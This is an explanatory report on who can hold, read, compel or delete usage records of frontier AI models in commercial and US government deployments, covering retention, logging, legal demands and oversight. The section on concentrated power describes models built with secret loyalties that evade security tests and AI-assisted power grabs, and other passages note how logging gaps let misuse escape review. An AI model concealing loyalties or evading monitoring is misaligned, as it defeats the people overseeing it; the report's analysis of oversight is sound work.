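# Who holds and can read usage records of frontier AI models in commercial and classified deployments

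## What is a usage record, and why does it matter who can read it?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. People usually reach these models over a network, and the computers that carry a request can store traces of it. A usage record is any of these traces, such as the words a person typed, the model's reply, the person's identity, the time, a safety score, or the actions the model took through other software. An audit trail is a set of usage records kept in sequence so that someone can later reconstruct who did what.

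Government officials use the same models as everyone else, through ordinary commercial services, services open only to government, or networks approved for classified data. The question of who can see that use became a public issue in the United States in 2025 and 2026, when a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) revealed much of the evidence.

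### The layers of a record

Different programs write different parts of a usage record, and these parts vary widely in what they can reveal about misuse.

The content layer consists of prompts (what the user typed or uploaded) and outputs (what the model returned). An investigator learns most from this layer because it usually shows what the user wanted, though not whether the user had legal authority to seek it or what the user did with the answer. This layer may also not exist. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud company, sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that a customer can log the full text of requests and responses, but that logging is off by default and the logs go only to storage in the customer's own account. Even with logging on, AWS does not capture calls that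 arrive by certain technical routes, so a log that looks complete may be missing some.

Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as which account made it, when, and to which version of the model. AWS keeps a separate log of calls, CloudTrail. According to *Flash Cards · Governance*, from the technical blog Barking Iguana, this log shows that someone called a model, and who, but doesn't include the text of the exchange. From metadata alone, an investigator could see that a small office had sent 40,000 requests over one weekend, but not whether they concerned payroll or protesters.

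Many services also run classifiers, smaller programs that rate a prompt or reply for signs of misuse. These safety scores help a reviewer find a few suspicious exchanges among millions, but a classifier catches only what its builders thought to look for. It might well rate a request for dossiers on citizens as harmless if the request is written in ordinary office language. The scores also don't always reach a log. On Bedrock, the customer has to configure CloudTrail to record the safety filters' evaluations, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*.

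When a model works as an agent, it can search databases, run code or send messages, and the software around it can keep an action trace that lists each step and its result. The trace is better evidence of what happened than a prompt, which shows only what someone asked for. But it covers only the connected tools, so it would not show a user copying the results by hand into another system.

Administrative events are changes to the system, such as a new permission, a loosened filter or disabled logging. They don't include what anyone asked, but they can show that somebody removed the other layers. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*. The rule searches CloudTrail for successful commands that delete or change the prompt-logging setting, and Elastic advises checking that the storage receiving the logs still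 belongs to the organisation. The rule is of little use if the person who switched off the prompt log also controls the log of administrative events.

### The parties and the networks

Up to four parties can stand between a government user and a model. The developer trained the model. The cloud host owns the servers that run it and may also be the developer. Google is both for Gemini, while Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's servers. An integrator is a contractor, such as Palantir, that builds the model into the software officials use. The customer agency employs the user. A single question may pass through the systems of all four parties or only two.

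The sensitivity of data determines which systems may handle it. For unclassified federal information in the cloud, the main check is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Rules announced in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) took effect in July. They changed the term "FedRAMP authorisation", which people still use, to FedRAMP Certification, and replaced the grades of Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, passing is not a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole government, although this is commonly believed.

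Whether FedRAMP applies depends on the use, so the same product can be in scope for one use and out of scope for another. FedRAMP treats a public chatbot as out of scope when officials give it only public or non-sensitive information, and an AI coding assistant as in scope when it works on an agency's private code. Systems that a single agency runs only for itself are generally out of scope too. The programme assesses whether a service is secure, but an official can still misuse a secure service. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* describes the programme as "not an oversight or enforcement body" and leaves audits to the White House budget office, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office.

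The Pentagon has its own scale, the impact level (IL), for the data that a cloud service may hold. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), lists four levels. IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. IL5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection and for unclassified national security systems. IL6 is for classified information up to Secret. Only clouds reserved for the department or the federal government qualify for IL6, and they must either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. A network approved for classified data and separated from the public internet is called a classified enclave. The guide does not cover work above Secret, which follows other policies.

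### Hold, read, compel, destroy

Four powers over a usage record matter here. Holding a record means possessing the stored data, and reading it means seeing what it contains. Compelling it means forcing someone else to disclose it by subpoena, statute or contract. Destroying it means deleting it or preventing the system from creating it.

Whoever has the record does not necessarily have all four, as DISA's encryption rules show. Military data in a commercial cloud must be capable of encryption with keys that only the department controls. Where a programme uses this arrangement, the cloud host stores data that it cannot read. The department can also destroy the data without the host's cooperation by erasing the key, which makes the data useless to everyone. DISA sensibly recommends this "cryptographic erasure" for cleaning up leaks and for leaving a vendor, but it would put usage records beyond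 recovery just as quickly. These keys protect data in storage, but a model normally needs readable text while it is answering, so whoever operates the running model may have another opportunity to see or copy it.

Different layers of a usage record can also have different owners. FedRAMP (2026) defines "federal customer data" as whatever an agency's users upload, store or otherwise supply to a cloud service, and excludes account information, metadata and telemetry that the provider generates. A prompt therefore counts as the agency's data, but the metadata showing who sent it and when does not, unless a contract transfers that usage data to the agency. Model outputs are harder to classify because the agency did not supply them, though they would presumably count once the agency stored them in the service.

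The clearest general rule compelling civilian agencies to share their logs is in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires agencies to give their logs on request to the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, but only after a known or suspected compromise of a federal network. An authorised official's misuse of an approved model would not obviously count as such a compromise. The minimum logs must allow an agency to determine a user's identity, the data that someone opened, changed or destroyed, and changes in privileges, but they need not include prompts or outputs. OMB also exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems, where outsiders can see least.

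### One request, followed through

Suppose an analyst at a civilian agency uses an integrator's application to ask the model to compile profiles of 200 named citizens from the agency's bulk data: travel records, purchased location data and archived social media posts. The model works as an agent, searching each dataset in turn and writing up what it finds. If every kind of logging is switched on, the request could create the following records.

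| Record | What it would contain | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The analyst's identity, device and time | Agency |
| Application history | The request as typed, the 200 names, the chosen datasets | Integrator or agency, depending on who runs the application |
| Call log | Time, model version and calling account | Cloud host, with a copy for the account's owner |
| Prompt log | Full text sent to the model and returned by it | Owner of the cloud account |
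| Safety score | A rating of the request or the reply | Whoever runs the classifier: developer, host or agency |
| Action trace | Each database search and its results | Integrator or agency, with matching entries in the databases' own logs |
| Finished profiles | The model's write-up of each person | Agency |
| Administrative events | Permissions granted, logging changed | Owner of the cloud account |

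The developer appears only once, and only as a possibility. The analyst's name could also be missing from some of the records. Applications often call a model through a shared account. The host's call log would then identify the integrator's software, and an investigator would have to match that log against the application history to find the person. If nobody had turned on the prompt log, the application history might hold the only copy of the request.

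Suppose next that the analyst splits the work into 200 separate requests over a month. Each request looks routine, and only someone who can put the records together in order can see the pattern. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six AI systems for surveillance, policing and targeting, including Flock Safety's number-plate readers and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It concludes that fragmented systems evade oversight because they are decentralised. A reviewer faces the same problem when usage records are scattered among four parties.

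Even a complete set of usage records would not settle whether the use was legal. An inquiry into a fraud ring and an inquiry into a newspaper's staff would produce records with the same structure. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to read the names and know, or be able to find out, who the people are and what authority the analyst had. Metadata and safety scores do not provide this information.

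### The case for review: concentrated power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most direct argument for caring about who can read usage records. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. The report argues that advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of AI projects could build secret loyalties into their systems that security tests don't detect. Or a few senior people could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman ability in planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and use it to gain power until a coup was possible.

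Usage records would help with some of these problems more than others. Exclusive access produces a record of requests, and an AI workforce produces a record of instructions. A secret loyalty is a property of the model and might leave nothing unusual in the records until it took effect, so the way to look for one is to test the model directly. Where records do help, they might be nearly the only evidence, because if software compiles the list of names that a clerk would once have compiled, no clerk can leak it or testify about it later.

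Outsiders have few substitutes for usage records. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) proposes looking for signs of AI-assisted writing in public documents, because governments' use of AI is hard to observe directly. Four of its ten sources, which include Chinese government-related ones, showed statistically significant signs by 2026, compared with baselines near zero in 2021. This is a clever way to measure adoption, but it cannot detect uses that never produce a public document, which are the kind that worry Davidson and colleagues.

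Later work also suggests that a reviewer is unlikely to find a plan for a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control might fail, cites research showing that democracies now erode more often through executives who expand their own powers than through classic coups. In the scenario it studies, officials still sign decisions, but machine-run infrastructure determines which ones are feasible. The evidence of this would be many requests made over a long time, most of them dull and many of them lawful.

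It is reasonable to ask for more proof here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about future systems and does not rest on a known case of an official using a frontier model to take power. For everyday unclassified work, the press, the courts and colleagues may well be enough. The case is stronger for classified use, because they see much less of it. But usage records would also fail as a correction mechanism if the people under suspicion held the only copy and could delete it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly argues that dividing control over computing offers protection only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery.

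### The surveillance objection

Anyone who can read usage records can use them to watch people. Prompts can be more revealing than email because people use models to think aloud. An official might ask how whistleblower protection works, draft a complaint about a superior, or test an argument against current policy. Ordinary users ask about their health, debts and marriages. A reviewer given broad access to catch plotters would also see all of this.

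The objection matters even to someone who cares only about concentrated power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the loss of individual privacy among the factors that could speed such concentration, because a regime that can collect and analyse mass data can use it to strengthen its control. The argument is about bulk data in general, but it applies especially well to a store of everyone's questions to an AI model. An executive trying to expand its powers could use a model to search the logs for disloyal staff.

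Some of the danger depends on how access works. A custodian can hold records that it cannot read. Reviewers can begin with metadata and open the text only for a stated reason, and the system can log every time they do. OMB describes some similar safeguards for ordinary security logs. At the top grade of its maturity scale, staff get access only at the moment they need it, and retiring old logs takes two approvals. Agencies only have to reach the grade below, which requires encryption and regular checks for tampering but neither of those controls.

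Such limits do not remove the objection, because someone must still be able to read the text in the cases that matter. But they make who can read the record more important than whether it exists. If only the executive branch can read its officials' prompts, dissenting staff suffer the full harm of surveillance, while the leaders whom Davidson and colleagues worry about face no new oversight.

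## Who can read usage records in commercial deployments?

An official who opens an ordinary Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini account gets the same terms as any other customer. Developers can see the most in commercial deployments, so these deployments show how much an outsider could learn from usage records under good conditions. What the developer sees depends on the type of account, whose servers run the model and, since June 2026, which model the customer chooses.

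### How long the records last

Users of consumer accounts mostly decide how long their chats are kept. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then clears it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user has agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. Withdrawing that permission later does not remove the chats from models Anthropic has already trained.

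When a business's staff chat with Claude in a product such as Claude for Work, their history is saved until someone deletes it. Other businesses use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes these customers' prompts and outputs within 30 days. However, if a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data tied to that feedback for five years.

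Anthropic may keep chats longer if a classifier flags them as breaking its rules. It may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. After the text is deleted, an investigator could still learn that a classifier had flagged a chat, but not what was in it.

OpenAI also keeps API logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, and it sets no maximum comparable to Anthropic's two years. Conversations that a customer chooses to save on OpenAI's servers stay there until the customer deletes them. The News Plaintiffs (2026), publishers suing OpenAI over copyright, quote the company telling a court that it holds even ChatGPT material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back".

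In 2025, Google kept Gemini app chats for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. For the Gemini API, Google kept logged prompts for 55 days to detect abuse.

### Which staff may read them

Anthropic bars employees from reading consumer conversations by default, unless a user shares a chat as feedback or the company needs to review one to enforce its rules. In the second case, only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read the chat. A separate small group works with chats that users have offered for training. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company removes the link to the user's identity before that group sees the chats.

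These are the company's own rules, and ordinary users cannot check them. The controls are stronger for business data from Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that every access to this data is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or change, and that eligible customers can get their own audit log of this access.

### Zero retention, and the models that don't allow it

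Many businesses want the developer to keep nothing, and for years they could negotiate an arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that under ZDR, the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the reply. That removes the content layer on the developer's side, although the customer may still have a copy. Anthropic's ZDR doesn't cover consumer accounts or most use of Claude's business chat products, and if an automated safety system flags a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. Even under OpenAI's version of ZDR, the company keeps an image for manual review if a scan detects possible child sexual abuse material in it.

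Anthropic narrowed ZDR on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It classed both as "Covered Models", meaning models capable enough to need extra safeguards, and required at least 30 days' retention for such models on every platform. For ordinary API requests, 30 days is the maximum. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, including the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

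The reason is the same problem as with the analyst who splits one task into 200 requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through, and each exchange in an espionage campaign may look harmless on its own.

OpenAI used the new rule as a selling point for Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August. The company believes the system will let it serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the system works. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated software compares related requests, and if it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the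 category and severity of the alert but never sees the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

OpenAI has nonetheless reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, on written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag.

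Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system, developed with more than 100 customers including some in the public sector, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software looks for misuse across a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to review anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal work. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS* gives 31 December 2026 as the end date of that offer for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon's cloud.

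This design makes sense for a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue trader, because the bank wants to catch the culprit. It works much less well if the customer's own leaders are misusing the model, since the warning then goes to them. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so Anthropic could presumably still block requests or close the account. But nobody outside the customer might have read what the account was doing.

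### When a cloud host sells the model

A developer can also be unable to see prompts because another company sells its model, even without a special privacy agreement. Amazon's Bedrock runs models in accounts that the models' developers cannot access, so by default the developers see neither prompts nor replies. Microsoft does not pass customers' prompts to OpenAI when it sells OpenAI's models on Azure. Amazon and Microsoft each do their own monitoring for abuse.

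For Claude, the answer depends on details that a buyer could easily miss:

| Where the customer gets Claude | Who processes the data for the customer | Where 30-day Covered Model data sits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | In Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Same policy as the Claude API |
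| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | In Google's cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Retention set for each Azure subscription |

Two customers can therefore both say they use Claude "on AWS" even though Anthropic holds one customer's records and Amazon holds the other's.

It isn't entirely clear what Anthropic can see of Covered Model traffic on Bedrock. Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Amazon's cloud. But AWS requires customers who want certain models to select a setting called "provider_data_share", which instructs AWS to retain data and share it with the model's developer as the developer requires. AWS gives Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model that is unavailable without the right setting. The two statements could both be true if Anthropic's systems examine the data inside Amazon's cloud, or if only flagged material leaves it. Either way, the setting shows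 that a developer can refuse to supply its best models through a reseller unless it gets visibility into their use.

### What an employer can read

A business customer's administrators can often read more than the developer's staff can. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations the chats, files and projects from their staff's accounts, and an activity feed that goes back six years. It can also collect transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in tools such as Claude Code, and keeps those for six years by default. Sessions under zero retention don't appear.

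The organisation sets how long staff chats are kept, but a user can delete one sooner, so an employee who wanted to hide a conversation might be able to remove its text. OpenAI appears to give staff less control. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises ChatGPT's enterprise terms as leaving end users without sole control over who sees their conversations or when they are deleted.

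Managers at a government agency with an ordinary enterprise account could therefore read their staff's questions about whistleblower protection as easily as any others. The API doesn't provide a ready-made chat history, so the customer's own application has to log what people ask. If it doesn't, the developer's 30-day copy may be the only record.

### Warrants and subpoenas

American investigators can force a developer to disclose records, but they need stronger legal authority for text than for account details. OpenAI (2025) sets out these requirements in its policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

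If an investigator asks OpenAI to preserve a user's data, the company will keep it for 90 days, and for another 90 if the investigator asks again. This can save logs that would otherwise be deleted after a month, but it can't recover data the company has already deleted or never stored. A subpoena or court order is enough to get non-content data such as a name, email address or payment history. For prompts and outputs, OpenAI requires a search warrant or its equivalent. The demand must identify the account and the period, so a request for everyone who discussed a subject doesn't satisfy the policy. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids that or the circumstances are exceptional. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, it may disclose data without legal process.

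Anthropic follows broadly the same approach, but it also encourages agencies to seek data directly from the business customer where possible. If the customer were itself an agency under investigation, Anthropic would be encouraging investigators to seek the data from the agency they were investigating.

The published numbers are small but rising. This table combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for the second half of 2025 with the newer totals in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

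| Type of request | OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025: received (data disclosed) | OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026: received | Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025: received (data disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Non-content | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
| Emergency | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 (0) |

Requests to OpenAI for the text of conversations almost doubled in six months, to 146, which is still very few for a company with over a billion weekly users. The government can also make separate national security demands, using the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to seek content and national security letters to seek limited information about a user's identity. Companies may publish the number of these demands only as a range. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025 and Anthropic reported 0–99 for all of 2024, so each may have received none.

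Governments investigating users have nearly all of this access. If the user is a federal official, a federal warrant is possible only if prosecutors in the same executive branch decide to ask for one.

### Civil lawsuits and the 20 million chats

Private parties can compel disclosure too. A litigant in a lawsuit that does not involve OpenAI can subpoena it for a user's data, but OpenAI (2026) accepts only subpoenas that come from, or pass through, a California court. It may also object if the litigant has not first tried to get the data from their opponent. Litigants have far more leverage when they are suing the developer itself.

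The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, Ziff Davis and others have since joined the suit (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to measure how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI protested that the order violated its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein kept it in force in June (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025). The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September.

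The publishers next asked to read a sample of 120 million logs, but settled for OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, at least as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the company wanted to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, arguing that disclosure on this scale violated the federal rule that discovery must be proportionate to the case.

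OpenAI delivered a first version on 15 December, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result "unusable". Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, and MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. OpenAI supplied a less redacted set on 22 January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

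A court can make a developer disclose records on a huge scale, but the News Plaintiffs' case against OpenAI suggests that many records can be lost first. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs and compressed tens of billions of consumer chats into an unsearchable form. They also allege that it kept deleting records after the May 2025 order, and as a result had to replace over a million of the 20 million selected conversations. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already done so.

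These are an opponent's allegations, and the public copy of the motion redacts much of the testimony behind them. OpenAI replied on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats, under tight controls on copying and printing, and notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in a different case.

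The publishers say OpenAI told them it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise customers. For government use, this claim matters more than the dispute over deletion. If it is right, a court could not get those records by ordering OpenAI to produce them. A litigant would have to seek them from each customer, which for official use is the agency.

### What developers have found by looking

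Developers act on what they see. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also bans people for connecting from unsupported countries, so the total doesn't measure dangerous use. Users appealed about 398,000 of the bans and Anthropic reversed about 42,000, which shows that monitoring at this scale leads to tens of thousands of mistaken bans that users contest.

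The developers' threat reports show some of what usage records can reveal. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities, including some whose users had asked ChatGPT to help draft proposals for large-scale monitoring of social media.

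The OpenAI case is the closest precedent for this kind of review. People who seemed to work for a state used a commercial account to plan surveillance, and a company outside that state's control could read their requests, recognise the purpose and make it public. It is much less certain that a developer would do the same to its own government, which may also be a large customer.

A company can find some patterns of use without anyone reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, uses Claude to summarise each conversation and then groups similar summaries. Claude writes a description of each group that leaves out private details, and staff see these descriptions only for groups with enough users. Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, whose individual requests looked unremarkable. But because it drops small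 groups to protect privacy, it could also miss patterns of use in a small office inside a ministry.

### What the law makes companies record and report

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include several in policing and migration, but a general chatbot doesn't qualify merely because it is powerful. The required logs need not contain every prompt. Under Article 21, a national authority can demand access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from all of these duties, whether a public body or a private company operates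 them.

American state laws on frontier AI focus on disasters, and they would give states a company's account of an incident rather than its usage records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Such incidents include stolen model weights and loss of control over a model. An official compiling dossiers on 200 citizens would not qualify. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer, so a federal contract could override the reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes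 effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

### Who has which power

| Party | Hold | Read | Compel | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | Own saved chats | Own saved chats | Only through a court | Own chats, but not flagged copies or those under a legal hold |
| Business customer | Its own logs and exports | Staff chats, through compliance tools | Only by contract or through a court | Yes, through retention settings |
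| Developer selling directly | Usually 30 days for API use; longer for saved or flagged chats | A few approved staff, mainly for flagged chats | Can make retention a condition of access | Yes, unless the law requires it to keep them |
| Developer selling through a cloud host | Often nothing | Often nothing | Can make data sharing a condition of access | Only what it holds |
| Cloud host | Whatever its service retains | Under its own terms | Only by contract or through a court | Yes, under its own terms |
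| US investigators | Copies that they obtain | Text with a warrant; account data with a subpoena | Yes | No, but they can have records preserved |
| Civil litigant | Copies under court controls | What the judge allows | Yes, through the judge | No |
| Independent auditor | No | Only by invitation | No | No |

The Anthropic and OpenAI terms described here do not give independent auditors a right to read customers' prompts, and neither do SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The publishers' lawyers and experts have come closest to having such access, but it took them more than a year of litigation to get a readable sample, which they wanted to search for copied articles.

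## What changes in government-only services on unclassified networks?

Vendors also sell versions of their models for government work. These services handle unclassified information, some of it sensitive, in environments that have passed stricter security checks than those for commercial accounts. Some are also available to contractors who support government work. The developer usually sees less than it would in a commercial account, except with its most capable models. When the developer can't read the text, the agency's own managers may not be able to read it either.

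### Services, users and authorisation levels

The most heavily used of these services is probably GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product. On 31 August 2026 it added Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three have clearance for IL5, the highest level for unclassified data.

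The portal had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September it had drawn more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The July figure may be a running total, in which case weekly use has grown by more than the difference between the two figures.

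The department had planned to include Claude but dropped it when Anthropic would not accept "any lawful use" terms. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld one version of that designation on 25 September. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says the designation covers only work done directly under the department's contracts.

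OpenAI says over a million public sector workers use its products. It now offers governments ChatGPT without a licence fee, instead of the usual $15 per user per month.

The main services have different authorisations and operators. Vendors still use FedRAMP's old grade names.

| Service | Authorisation | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | FedRAMP High | Anthropic, on Palantir's platform |
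| Claude on Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High and IL5, granted model by model | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, government configuration | FedRAMP High | Google |
| ChatGPT FedRAMP | FedRAMP Moderate | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Gov | Depends on the agency's own Azure cloud | The agency |
| OpenAI's API and Codex in GovCloud | FedRAMP High and IL5 | Amazon |
| Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | IL5 | The Department of War runs the portal |

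GovCloud is Amazon's separate cloud region for US government work and regulated industries.

### Claude for Government keeps the text on the user's computer

Claude for Government is a desktop application. Anthropic says conversations stay on the user's device. Requests pass through its service to the model inside Palantir's security boundary, and the service records metadata about each request but not its text. Anthropic cannot view the conversations, and the application never sends it usage or error reports.

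This arrangement rules out the human review that Anthropic can do on flagged commercial chats. It is less certain whether any automated check for misuse remains. Anthropic says the service has no built-in gate for inspecting content, but it was answering a question about data leaks, so a misuse classifier might still run alongside the model.

In most modes the application writes an audit log to the user's disk. The log contains the prompts, the replies, what each connected tool received and returned, and the permissions the user granted. This is nearly all the detail an investigator could want, but the log is stored on the computer of the person under investigation. The application does not send it anywhere or encrypt it, and chat history does not sync between devices. Unless the agency makes its own backups, the only copy could be lost if the laptop is lost or wiped.

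An agency can collect the text centrally by turning on a setting that sends prompts, replies and tool content to a logging server the agency runs, and never to Anthropic. The setting is off by default. If the agency connects a server and leaves it off, the agency gets a list of tool calls, with the name of the tool, the outcome, the duration and whether the user approved the call.

Suppose the analyst who compiled profiles of 200 citizens had used this service with the default settings. The agency could see which model the analyst had used and that the analyst had used it heavily that month, but the names of the 200 people would be on the analyst's laptop. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because usage exports contain only metering data and an agency can therefore answer a request from its inspector general (its internal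 watchdog) "without moving sensitive material". That is reasonable for an inquiry into spending, but an inspector general investigating the profiles would need the laptop itself unless the agency had already turned on central collection.

### Who runs the logs inside the agency

Anthropic's commercial Compliance API gives an organisation the text of its staff's chats. Anthropic says the government version, which has the same name, returns administrative events such as sign-ins, role changes and new access keys, but nothing that users type.

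Two groups of agency officials control this feed. Administrators of a single organisation, such as one office, can create a key that retrieves that organisation's events. Tenant administrators can see events for every organisation in the tenant, which might be a whole department. They can also switch the feed off, which stops existing keys from working.

The feed goes back only 30 days, so an agency that wants a longer history has to copy the events into its own system before they expire. If its software falls more than 30 days behind, it cannot recover the older events from the feed. A tenant administrator who disabled the feed for two months, by mistake or deliberately, could therefore leave a permanent gap in the agency's copy, even though the feed is supposed to record administrators' own actions.

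There is some protection against vendor misconduct. Two people must approve sensitive operations on Anthropic's side. The agency can see that Anthropic's staff or systems did something to its account, but the log by design leaves out the employee's name.

### OpenAI's products put the records in different places

ChatGPT FedRAMP is much closer to a commercial account. OpenAI owns and manages it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says its retention policies are identical to those of ChatGPT Enterprise. Under those policies, OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, unless the workspace's owners set a limit of 90 days or more. The agency also gets OpenAI's compliance tools, which work as they do for any large business.

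OpenAI still holds the text of chats in the FedRAMP version of its product, whereas Anthropic's equivalent is built so that Anthropic does not. OpenAI says it applies extra access restrictions to this version and does not train on the data. Neither promise rules out abuse monitoring, and the published description doesn't suggest that OpenAI has turned it off. An agency that needs to know which OpenAI employees can open a flagged chat would have to get that from its contract.

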